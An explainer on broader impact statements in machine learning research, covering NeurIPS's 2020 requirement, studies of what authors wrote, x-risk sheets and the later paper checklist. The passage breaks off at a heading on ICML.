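# Impact statements in machine learning papers: the NeurIPS requirement, x-risk sheets and what they changed

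## What is an impact statement, and what did NeurIPS require in 2020?

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper in which the authors discuss the consequences of their work, including who might benefit from it, who might misuse it, and what could happen if it fails. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in artificial intelligence, required a "broader impact statement" in every submission. It replaced this requirement with a paper checklist in 2021. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed the x-risk sheet for AI safety papers, a questionnaire with a narrower focus on how the work relates to threats to humanity's survival and long-term future.

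Both rest on the assumption that researchers who have to write about consequences will think about them, and that the thinking or the writing will change something. Knowing how a machine learning conference works helps in judging this assumption, because the pressure on authors comes from the conference.

### How a conference chooses its papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which select papers by peer review. Other researchers read each submission and advise on whether to accept it. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) describe the hierarchy for that year's conference. A reviewer read four to six submissions, an area chair oversaw around twenty submissions, and a senior area chair oversaw about seven area chairs. The programme chairs ran the whole process and made the final decisions with the senior area chairs. Neither reviewers nor area chairs knew who had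 written a paper, and the authors did not know who was reviewing it.

Full papers were due on 5 June. Area chairs then had two weeks to identify papers they thought very unlikely to succeed, and if a senior area chair agreed, the conference rejected the paper without review (a desk rejection). Reviewers assessed the rest using a form. According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), the form covered the paper's strengths, weaknesses, correctness, clarity, relation to earlier work and reproducibility, and ended with an overall score from 1 to 10. Authors had a week in August to answer the reviews in a single page. Reviewers discussed the answers, and decisions went out on 25 September.

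NeurIPS accepted 1,903 of 9,467 full submissions in 2020, or about one in five, and desk-rejected 11 percent, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020). *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, which reports trials at another leading conference, gives as a reason for them that publication in top venues often has a significant effect on a researcher's career. Luck also plays a part in acceptance. *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020), a researcher's blog post, describes acceptance as "something of a weighted dice roll", and an experiment the following year gave that some support. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers, and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw. This rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected.

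Authors facing this kind of competition will add almost any section a conference requires, but they have reason to spend as little time as possible on a section that doesn't affect the paper's score.

### Funders asked first

Research funders had been asking applicants about impact for years before NeurIPS did. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, an early analysis of the NeurIPS rule, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) looked at these older schemes to see what a conference could expect. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications on intellectual merit and broader impacts. UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 programme also had applicants include indicators of impact in their proposals. Some scientists liked being made to reflect by the NSF's broader impacts criterion, while others found it confusing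 or burdensome and complained about the quality of what applicants wrote. Because funders word their criteria in terms of public benefit and societal need, applicants have little reason to mention harm.

One British pilot did ask about harm directly. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had nanoscience researchers attach a risk register to their applications, listing any environmental, health, societal or other impacts and any ethical concerns. Most applicants wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future societal ones. In interviews afterwards, they said they had lacked guidance on how to assess impact and had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who engaged with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The pilot was the closest thing to a trial run for asking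 thousands of machine learning researchers the same question, and its results were discouraging.

### The proposal to use peer review

The Future of Computing Academy, then a new group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, took the idea of impact statements from grant funding to peer review. In March 2018 twelve researchers published a blog post on its site, which later circulated as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They argued that computing researchers habitually write about the benefits of their work and leave out the damage. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote only about what treatments cure and ignored the side effects.

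As a remedy, they proposed that reviewers of papers and grant proposals use their power as gatekeepers to make authors consider all reasonable broader impacts, negative as well as positive. For example, a proposal for robots that care for older people at home would have to discuss the effect on the jobs of the more than one million people who work in home healthcare in the United States, as well as the savings. They also wanted authors to cite research or reputable media for each impact they claimed. As a lenient first test of what counts as "reasonable", the group suggested that authors address any relevant negative impact that had already received significant media coverage.

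If a paper would do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues wanted its authors to describe policies or further technology that could tip the balance. If grant applicants could not make such a case, reviewers should be very critical of the proposal, because taxpayers should not fund work that hurts them. Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper without such a case, but they wanted the research community to count a record of choosing harmful projects against a person in hiring and tenure decisions. At the review stage, they would penalize concealing a paper's impacts. In one of their examples, a paper that predicts illness from people's social media data and does not mention privacy and discrimination would face rejection for misrepresenting its impacts.

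The group expected that, as a result, researchers would change the technologies they built, support for policies to mitigate harms would grow, work on reducing harms would be rewarded more, and computer scientists would read more social science. It presented these as hypotheses and offered no data to support them.

### What NeurIPS required

NeurIPS took up the idea two years later, when its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement of "potential broader impact" covering their work's ethical aspects and future societal consequences, positive and negative. In a blog post that Prunkl and colleagues quote, the organisers explained that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Michael Littman, the conference's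 communications chair, said that the statements would appear publicly with each paper. Elsewhere, people were proposing to ban some technologies outright or to limit buying them without an impact assessment. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) groups the NeurIPS rule instead with efforts to instil ethical practice during research, before a technology becomes a product.

The practical rules are in a list of questions and answers that NeurIPS (2020) kept for authors, and they were mild:

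- The statement cost no space. A submission could have eight pages of content, and the statement went on the additional pages, before the references.
- Every submission had to contain the section, but authors could write that a discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. A statement that does only this is an opt-out.
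- Reviewers would check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but no paper could fail solely because of this section.

NeurIPS supplied wording for the statements. Theorists could write "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Everyone else got a template paragraph with blanks for a positive impact, a negative impact and the possible consequences of a system failure. For fuller guidance, the organisers referred authors to Hecht's white paper and blog post and to a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group.

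NeurIPS adopted the question that Hecht and colleagues had wanted asked, but left out most of what was meant to make authors answer it well. It did not require references or make a poor answer grounds for rejection. Its model sentences were also close to the boilerplate that Hecht and colleagues had discouraged, text that authors could reuse from one paper to the next. NeurIPS did go further in one respect, by putting the question to every author at once, including those in mathematical subfields where nobody had asked it before. The 2018 proposal had invited individual reviewers to start applying the standard on their own.

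Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with older forms of oversight. Institutional review boards approve research on human subjects before it begins. Some ACM conferences, mostly in networking and security, make their own ethical assessment of papers that involve users or user data.

| | Research covered | Consequences considered | Benefits or harms | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
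| NeurIPS 2020 | All but very theoretical work | Broad, including future applications | Both | After the research |
| Institutional review boards | Research on human subjects | Direct effects of the research process | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | Direct effects of the research process | Both | After the research |
| Research funders | All | Broad | Mainly benefits | Before the research |

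In this comparison, only NeurIPS asked directly about the wider harms of a piece of research. But it asked at submission, when the experiments were over. An author who discovers a problem then can add a warning, withdraw the paper, or choose differently next time, while a scientist who discovers one when applying for a grant can still plan a different project.

### What happened to a flagged paper

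NeurIPS introduced the statement together with a separate assessment of papers that raised ethical concerns. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the announcement of a workshop at that year's conference, describes both as new mechanisms of ethical oversight, introduced because existing research norms had failed to deal with the impacts of AI research. The two are easily confused, but the review form had a separate question for each. In Question 11, reviewers answered yes, no or partially to whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work. In Question 12, they judged whether the research itself raised ethical concerns, for example through methods or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias", or through a primary purpose of harm or injury.

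A reviewer who answered yes to question 12 briefly explained the ethical concern and was supposed to ignore it when scoring the paper. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper could go to additional reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. The conference reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

Only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics advisers, and there were 13 of them in 2020, according to Prunkl and colleagues, who cite the programme chairs' own analysis of that year's reviewing. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic data sets. Prunkl and colleagues do not say what happened to the other two, or how many of the seven had to meet each condition. Still, a deficient impact section could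 make the acceptance of an otherwise good paper conditional, even though the rules did not allow rejection for that reason alone.

Thirteen papers is about one in every 730 submissions. This count leaves out papers that may have raised ethical concerns but had weak technical reviews, because they were dropped before any ethicist saw them. Later figures were counted on a different basis. In a review of the process, NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 (4.37 percent of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.77 percent). NeurIPS still rarely rejected papers on ethical grounds, and in 2021 it rejected only one for that reason.

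Reviewers had struggled with such decisions before. In 2015 the ACM conference SIGCOMM received a study of internet censorship for which researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test whether websites were accessible. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers who pay close attention to ethics can still struggle if their field has not agreed on what is acceptable.

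### What NeurIPS did not ask

In 2020, NeurIPS did not require authors to write about existential risk or to say whether a paper contributed more to safety than to the power of AI systems. The conference's list of subjects included AI safety under "Social Aspects of ML", along with fairness, accountability and privacy, but the form had no separate question about it.

An existential risk is a risk that could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. A disaster from which civilisation recovers does not meet this definition, however many people it kills. Some researchers believe that advanced AI poses such a risk, and part of AI safety aims to reduce it.

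General capabilities are a model's performance on ordinary tasks such as classification, reasoning, planning and following instructions. Most machine learning research aims to improve them. People worried about existential risk see both benefits and dangers in that progress, since a more capable system can also do more damage if its makers cannot control it.

A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. For example, a team might train a language model to follow its users' intentions more closely, hoping to make it less dangerous. The same training may also make the model better at nearly everything, and so help speed up the development the team was worried about. Whether the work improves safety overall depends on which effect is larger.

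Under the 2020 rules, such a paper could have met the requirement with a paragraph on privacy or job losses, without mentioning the trade-off. It could also have discussed the trade-off, because "future societal consequences" is broad enough to cover existential risk. The x-risk sheet later included a direct question about it for safety researchers.

### How a statement might work

Prunkl and colleagues sort the possible benefits under four headings. The first is anticipation. Authors understand their own method and its weaknesses better than most outsiders do, so they may spot early an application or a technical risk that others would miss. This could shorten the lag between a disruptive technology and its regulation.

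Impact statements can also lead to action. An author who foresees a harm can look for a technical remedy or change the direction of the research, legislators can act before the product exists, and the public can put pressure on companies. Reflection and awareness work more slowly, as a generation of researchers used to considering impacts may come to choose its projects differently. Coordination requires many statements, which together could show where researchers agree about a risk, which would help policymakers, and where they disagree. They could also draw in experts from other fields.

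The four depend on different things. Coordination requires the published text to be informative and somebody to read it, while reflection needs no reader. A researcher might think hard about the consequences of her work, write two dull sentences and start a different project the following year. That would be a real benefit, but her statement wouldn't show it. This makes the requirement hard to evaluate. Studies of what authors wrote can detect failures of anticipation and coordination fairly well, but they are a much poorer guide to what authors thought.

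Prunkl and colleagues were far from sure that the requirement would work, and they warned that it could do harm. Statements could be uninformative, biased or overly speculative. Writing them could breed resentment, which might then spread to responsible research in general. Reducing ethics to a short paragraph might also trivialise it by suggesting that a computer scientist can work out a technique's social consequences alone. They noted that it might seem just as inappropriate to ask ethicists whether a concept such as fairness has a computationally feasible implementation. The requirement could also give the impression that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is a box to tick at the end. UK Research and Innovation had dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted impact embedded in the project proposal.

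The most serious predicted harm is a false sense of security. If authors overstate the benefits, or play down or omit some of the risks, readers may still believe that someone has checked the risks, in which case a poor statement does more damage than a missing one.

Prunkl and colleagues had reasons to expect poor statements. A single machine learning technique may have uses in a vast range of fields, and even specialists find it hard to foresee the effects of each. The organisers had said little about the purpose of the statements, which could have been to raise awareness, to catch unethical research or to start a debate. Researchers were short of time, and writing the statement left them less of it for the paper. Many also work for companies, which have commercial and legal reasons to prefer that their staff write about minor risks. Prunkl and colleagues suggested clearer aims, example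 statements, outside experts and prizes for good work, but warned that researchers would copy guidance that was too prescriptive and struggle if it prescribed too little.

### Objections and replies

Hecht and colleagues had foreseen several objections in 2018, and most of them came back in some form when the requirement became real.

The most obvious objection to impact statements is that nobody can predict how people will use a piece of research. Hecht and colleagues replied that researchers already make such predictions in grant proposals, which are full of confident claims about the good a project will do, but leave out the harms. They added that some harms are easy to foresee, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on employment. The point about grant proposals is strong. The point about foreseeable harms works for applications but much less well for general methods. A faster optimisation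 algorithm has thousands of uses, and its author may have nothing to say that would not apply equally to every other such algorithm. NeurIPS conceded this when it allowed authors to opt out.

Authors and reviewers might also disagree about what counts as a harm, or about how to weigh harms against benefits. Hecht and colleagues answered that the two seldom need to agree, because authors only have to list the impacts. They admitted that some of the first authors to face the rule would probably suffer unfairly while standards were still forming. They expected their own papers to be among those affected, but thought this a small drawback.

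They discouraged boilerplate, but held that even a stock paragraph about negative impacts would improve on papers that almost never mentioned any. Their main disagreement with Prunkl and colleagues is over whether silence is the worst outcome. If a false sense of security is worse, a compulsory statement can do harm.

Some of the suspicion was political. On LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about existential risk write, Ofer pointed out the new clause in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to...*. Wei Dai, a regular contributor, asked in reply whether it was good or bad, and wondered if "wokeness" was a stepping stone to a more enlightened morality that would carry AI research along with it, or if it would collapse after doing a lot of damage. Prunkl and colleagues listed political polarisation among the requirement's possible harms. They offered no simple remedy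 beyond open deliberation about whether the requirement was worth keeping.

The most lasting objection is that machine learning researchers have no training in social consequences and so are the wrong people to ask about them. The standard answer is that they understand the technology in more detail than their critics do. Jessica Hullman, who had worked on studies of the 2020 statements, found this unconvincing in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). She saw a contradiction in believing both that the consequences of research take careful thought to uncover and that people who have never considered them will describe them well. She proposed that authors instead discuss impacts in the related-work section, citing what critics and ethicists have already published. Authors know how to survey a literature, expect trouble if they miss an important reference,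 and often write that section early, when there may still be time to change the project.

A commenter on her post argued that compulsory citations would be worse than vacuous statements, which only waste time. He thought authors would rush at the deadline to find any critical paper that fitted, and that the rule would reward whoever published the first citable critique of each technique, even if the critique was bad. He also asked for evidence that impact statements had ever done anything except pad papers, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement, then checking a year later whether the research in that half looked any less ethical.

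## What did authors write in 2020?

Most authors wrote one short paragraph. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the broader impact statements of all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. Both were shorter than the 191-word example NeurIPS had given authors.

The length of the statements varied widely by subject. Statements in theory and optimisation papers averaged 117 and 118 words, while those in applications averaged 203 and those in "social aspects of machine learning" 211. Among the applications, statements in health papers averaged 265 words and those in computer vision papers only 166, although computer vision is the field behind face recognition. Statements in natural language processing papers averaged 340 words, or 223 without one very long statement.

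Papers whose authors all worked in the United States had longer statements than papers whose authors all worked in China (182 words against 135). Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the language barrier may be one reason, since NeurIPS papers have to be in English, and that attitudes to AI ethics may be another, but they tested neither explanation. Academic and industry papers differed little, which is some evidence against the idea that companies kept their staff from writing. This does not show whether companies influenced what their staff wrote, and about a third of the papers had both academic and industry affiliations. Google appears on 13 percent of the papers, and African institutions appear on three papers.

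### Who opted out

To count how many authors had used the opt-out, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that every statement longer than 60 words was a real attempt. They read and labelled the remaining 361 statements, almost one in five, by hand.

Many of these were plain opt-outs, but 74 were ambiguous. Some authors implied that the section did not apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications. One wrote that a method "brings risk" and did not elaborate. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10 percent of all papers.

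The hard cases don't change the result much. Counting none of them as opt-outs would give a total of 140 (7 percent), and counting all of them would give 214 (11 percent). The 60-word limit is a bigger weakness, because it misses authors who took 80 words to explain why their work had no consequences. The true share of authors who declined to discuss impact is therefore probably above 10 percent.

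Opt-outs were most common where NeurIPS had expected them. A quarter of theory papers and 24 percent of optimisation papers opted out, against 2 percent in applications and 1 percent in social aspects. Ashurst and colleagues find it encouraging that the other three quarters of theory papers included a statement although the rules excused them. Some authors may have reflected on their work, but others may only have been cautious, since a few sentences took little effort and an opt-out might have annoyed a reviewer.

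### The shortest statement and the longest

The shortest statements read "Not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues give the example of *Proximity Operator of the Matrix Perspective Function and its Applications*, by Joong-Ho Won, a statistician at Seoul National University. Won derived a way to compute a certain operation on matrices and an algorithm that did so in at most eight steps in his experiments. Other researchers could build the algorithm into statistical software for almost any purpose, so Won had little to say about its particular consequences and did not pretend otherwise.

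The longest statement, at 4,337 words, is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. The statement concentrates on harms. Brown, Mann and colleagues explained that they did not necessarily think the harms outweighed the benefits, but wanted to encourage others to study and reduce the harms. In the preprint, the section covers misuse, bias and energy use.

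Brown and colleagues assessed misuse as security analysts do, by asking what attackers could do, who they are and what incentives they have. They listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and abuse of legal processes as possible misuses. They also monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-sponsored groups. They found some discussion of misuse after OpenAI released the earlier model GPT-2 in spring 2019, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments. They concluded that low- and mid-skilled attackers were not an immediate threat, but warned that more reliable models could change this.

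For the part on bias, Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how likely a male word and a female word were to come next. The male word was more likely for 83 percent of the occupations. They also averaged the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability, so a negative score means a lean towards men. The score was −1.11 for the neutral wording, −2.14 when the opening described a "competent" worker, and −1.15 for an "incompetent" one. In other tests, text generated about Black people had the lowest sentiment score in five of seven models, and words such as "terrorism" occurred more often with Islam than with other religions. They warned that sentiment scores can also reflect history, because text about slavery, for example, is bound to contain negative words.

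Few teams could have written this section. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had 31 authors, including two policy researchers, a policy manager and OpenAI's policy director, according to the company's press statement. The paper's list of contributions credits individual authors with the fairness and threat analyses. Some of the thinking also seems to predate the requirement, which NeurIPS announced in 2020, because the findings from the forums go back to 2019. The longest statement is therefore weak evidence that the rule made anybody think harder, although the rule may have affected how much OpenAI published in the paper.

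On NeurIPS's review page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), all four reviewers praise the discussion of impact or misuse. One thought the section could make "a great NeurIPS paper in itself", and another wanted more of it in the main text, with some experimental results moved to the appendix to make room. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, so its reviews may not be typical.

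### Which consequences they discussed

Word counts cover the whole collection but miss much of the meaning. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) qualitatively analysed a sample of 300 statements. They grouped passages into themes, including the areas of life or technology that authors expected their work to affect. A statement could fall under several themes or none.

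Ashurst and colleagues compared these themes with the most frequent words in all 1,898 statements, and found broad agreement:

| Area | Share of the 300 statements | Related words in all statements, with number of uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 24% | biases (334), bias (307), fairness (243) |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | robust (309), adversarial (296), robustness (260) |
| Privacy | 19% | privacy (403) |
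| Environment | 10% | none among the 30 most frequent societal words |
| Interpretability | 10% | none among the 30 most frequent societal words |
| Labour | 6% | none among the 30 most frequent societal words |

Bias is the most common of these areas, but only 24% of the 300 statements mention it. If the 300 are a random sample, the share for all papers should be within about five percentage points of that figure. The coding also depends on the readers' judgement, and the error from that is harder to estimate.

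Together, the two sets of figures also suggest that authors treated each subject briefly. If 19 percent of all statements raised privacy, that makes about 360 statements, and the word occurs 403 times, or just over once per statement. This comparison is rough, because some authors will have written about surveillance or personal data without using the word, but it is consistent with authors giving privacy only a sentence.

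Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors wrote only about the effect on their own technical field. Robustness, for example, is a technical property. It means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading, and an author can promise more of it without having considered society at all. Such a statement tells readers little more about who could be hurt than an opt-out does, but the figures on length count it as a full statement.

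Authors also disagreed about what NeurIPS was asking. Ashurst and colleagues found that some considered only impacts that were new with their paper, some looked for immediate impacts, for example within six months, and others wrote about reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers can repeat the results. A few followed the bullet points in the conference's template one by one. This makes omissions difficult to interpret. An author who leaves out job losses may never have thought of them, or may have thought that NeurIPS wanted only problems specific to the paper.

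### More about benefits than harms

Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance between good and bad consequences by counting words. They took synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and counted how often authors used words from each set without negating them.

| Synonyms of | "positive" | "negative" | "strength" | "limitation" |
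| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average uses per statement | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Statements with at least one | 90% | 80% | 60% | 37% |

They call the method a crude proxy. It misses benefits and harms described without a synonym of "positive" or "negative", such as a claim that a method could help hospitals diagnose cancer or a warning that governments could use it to track protesters. It is impossible to tell from the counts which of these omissions is more common. Machine learning researchers also use both words in technical senses, as in "false positive", and a count gives a stock phrase the same weight as a carefully argued warning.

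A gap of one word per statement would be weak evidence by itself, but people who read the statements came to a similar view. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors left out negative consequences, some declared that there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give examples of how this happens from 35 accepted papers that were available as preprints before the conference. Some authors used the statement to promote their work, presenting a technical advance as if it were a benefit to society. One team listed robotics as a further use of its method and praised the field's potential to revolutionise technology, without saying whom this would help. Others weighed a harm against an unrelated benefit. A paper on labelling videos acknowledged downstream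 risks but said that the positive impact of foundational research on public data sets "far outweighs" them.

Boyarskaya and colleagues also noticed that authors tended to count benefits to companies and governments, and to think of harm as something that happens in war or a mass disaster, or as an obstacle to deploying the technology. Authors tended to overlook the people a system ranks or describes, such as musicians on a streaming service, who are easy to forget because they may neither use the system nor build it.

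These observations come from a small and uneven sample. Boyarskaya and colleagues could read only papers that their authors had posted early, and some authors may have revised their statements before final publication. The list of themes is useful as a catalogue of mistakes, but it doesn't include figures for how common each one was.

### Uncertainty and responsibility

Nanayakkara and colleagues treated uncertainty as a separate theme and also looked at what authors recommended for preventing harm. The quotations in Boyarskaya and colleagues' paper illustrate both.

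Some authors were far too sure of themselves. One team wrote that if its method failed in extreme circumstances, it would confuse researchers or engineers but "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Another team described its work as mainly theoretical, which made the broader impact "difficult to ascertain". Boyarskaya and colleagues list this second statement among the encouraging examples, because the team admits a limit to what it knows. They list a very similar sentence among the worrying examples, in which another team called its work theoretical "and so is its likely current broader impact". Admitting that the impact is unknown is different from claiming that it is only theoretical, but a hurried author can slip from one to the other by changing a few words. Boyarskaya and colleagues also warn that even acknowledging uncertainty can be a pitfall.

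Better statements were specific about what could go wrong. One noted that a model's overconfident predictions may lead to poor risk management. Another noted that crowd workers who label data by hand might lose that income.

Authors often blamed future harm on malicious users, careless engineers or biased data, and seldom on features of the method that invited misuse. One paper said that whether its effects were good or bad "really depends on the motivation of the users". The same paper is among the encouraging examples, because its authors considered the effects on researchers, engineers and society separately. A single statement could be both thoughtful and evasive, which is a problem for any study that gives each statement one grade.

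Many of these authors assumed that a general-purpose algorithm is neutral until someone applies it. Boyarskaya and colleagues challenge this assumption with the example of programs that classify the sentiment of a text. Researchers first developed them to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. A design choice that does no damage when the program misreads a review could be dangerous when it misreads a message from someone who is suicidal. The example shows that early technical decisions can matter later, but it also supports the authors who said they could not foresee the consequences, because someone building a classifier for product reviews would have been unlikely to think of suicide.

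### What authors said about the exercise

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers to learn how much thought went into the statements. Both worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, and they distributed the anonymous online survey through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Of the 50 people who answered, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, and the other 13 answered a separate set of questions. Most respondents were academics, and graduate students were the largest group by career stage.

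The vast majority of authors who submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and almost half said it was not challenging. Among those who struggled, some felt that their theory was so far from any practical use that they could only speculate, while others saw the statement as a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously.

Of the 37 submitters who responded to Abuhamad and Rheault, nearly 84 percent wrote the statement entirely within the team of authors. The other six, or 16 percent, took a different approach, such as asking for outside help. Ashurst and colleagues cite the 16 percent figure as possible evidence that the requirement prompted researchers to collaborate with other disciplines. But Abuhamad and Rheault do not say who gave the help, and it could have come from colleagues in the same field. Papers whose submitters sought help seemed to be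 rejected less often, but Abuhamad and Rheault doubt that so few answers can support a conclusion.

More than three quarters of submitters believed that the conference had not considered their statements at all, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43 percent were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate. These answers are consistent with the short statements in the proceedings, since an author who expects nobody to use the statement and does not know what a good one looks like has little reason to spend much time on it.

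Abuhamad and Rheault asked researchers whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement; 44 percent agreed and 56 percent disagreed. The 56 percent may include people who wanted a better version of the rule as well as people who wanted none, because the question was about framing. Postdocs and mid-career researchers were more favourable than students and senior researchers. When asked what would have helped them most, 92 percent of respondents chose examples of statements.

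In the written comments, one respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". Another expected the statements to become a formality once authors could look at earlier years' papers for "inspiration". Some supporters said the thought process was the most valuable part, and one said the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

Abuhamad and Rheault do not report whether anyone changed a project because of the statement. They asked respondents how they wrote it, how they thought it affected their submission and how they felt about the rule. Respondents chose to take part, and people with strong views in either direction are more likely to answer a survey on a controversial new rule. The percentages are therefore best taken as showing the range of attitudes, and the quotations may be more informative.

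### Safety and existential risk

The word "safety" occurs 202 times in the 1,898 statements, so at most about one statement in nine contains it. Ashurst and colleagues name safety as one of the established topics in the collection, alongside privacy, fairness and robustness.

The frequency of the word "safety" is not evidence of concern about advanced AI, because researchers also write about the safety of driverless cars, medical devices and factory robots. "Autonomous", "medical" and "robots" are also among the frequent words. We can't tell from a word count whether an author hopes to prevent traffic accidents or worries that people could lose control of a highly capable system.

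None of the four studies reports how many statements mention existential risk or general AI (a system that can do most human intellectual work). "Existential" is not among the 30 most frequent words on societal impact listed by Ashurst and colleagues. The last word on that list, "safety", appears 202 times, so we know only that authors used "existential" no more than 202 times. The data set is public and would be easy to search for these terms.

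The opt-out rates do not isolate safety research either, because the category "social aspects of machine learning" had only 77 papers and mixed AI safety with other subjects. The impact section in the preprint of the GPT-3 paper does not mention human extinction or a model escaping its makers' control, even though OpenAI employed people who worked on AI safety. The authors who looked only six months ahead excluded most long-term dangers.

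Boyarskaya and colleagues found a pattern in the preprints that bears more directly on safety research. Authors might present work on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) as good in itself and, because its aim was protective, not discuss its limitations or possible unintended harms. Papers on fairness sometimes had the same gap. The 2020 question gave researchers with a worthy aim no particular reason to examine whether their work achieved it.

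### The papers nobody could read

All the studies of the statements used accepted papers, so they leave out the four fifths of submissions that NeurIPS rejected. The programme chairs, whom Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, looked at the submissions as a whole. About 9 percent, or roughly 850 papers, had no impact section, although the rules required one. Most of the others had a section of about 100 words.

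The median in the proceedings was 138 words, so this figure suggests that statements in rejected papers were shorter. The difference doesn't show that longer statements helped papers get accepted. Careful authors may write both better papers and longer statements, and authors whose papers were accepted had time to add to the section before publication.

The 1,898 published statements come from authors who decided to go ahead with their papers, so they leave out abandoned projects. If a researcher started on the statement, realised that the method would mainly be useful for spying on people, and dropped the paper, the requirement would have worked as its supporters hoped, but there would be no published statement.

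## What replaced the 2020 requirement, and did the statements become boilerplate?

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a paper checklist, a set of questions about responsible research that authors answer with yes, no or not applicable. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a conference of similar standing, later made a separate impact statement compulsory but gave authors ready-made text to paste in.

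### From a section to a checklist

When the NeurIPS programme chairs replaced the requirement with a checklist, they still called the 2020 statements and the new ethics review "a huge step forward" (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). They had concluded from a survey of authors, a workshop at the 2020 conference and conversations with researchers that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it.

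The checklist grew out of a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. Most of the questions are about disclosure, such as whether the authors described the limitations of their work or included the code behind the main results. The chairs wanted authors to consider only negative societal impacts, and gave disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security as examples. Authors can add a short justification to each answer. The chairs generally preferred a yes, but said a no was sometimes fine and would not be grounds for rejection. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm.

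The chairs put the questions in the template authors use to write their papers, so that they would notice the questions before the deadline. This partly fixes the bad timing of the 2020 rule, although authors usually open the template when they already have results to write up.

The new rule on length was less helpful. In 2020, impact statements had not counted toward the page limit. Now any discussion of impact did, so it took up space that could have gone to results. The limit rose from eight pages to nine, and the chairs encouraged authors to give societal impacts priority in the extra space, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

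The question about harm seems to have become milder since then. ICML based its 2023 guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and asked authors "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts" of their work, with a few examples. The 2023 NeurIPS version, which Jessica Hullman quotes, begins with the condition "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". ICML may have reworded the question, so the condition could be older than 2023.

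In 2025 NeurIPS told authors that they did not need a section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider any potential negative impacts. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. Accepted papers also had to include the checklist in their final version, a step NeurIPS had only encouraged in 2021. Readers can therefore see when authors answered "no" or "not applicable".

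The 2026 rules are almost the same. The NeurIPS handbook for that year also includes a code of ethics, under which authors should communicate the known or anticipated consequences of their research, for instance in the checklist or a separate section. The code lists eight areas of particular concern. The first is safety, which covers foreseeable situations where the technology could harm, injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. An author could discuss existential risk under that heading, but the code does not mention it and has no question about whether the work makes AI systems more capable in general.

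### ICML requires a statement and supplies one

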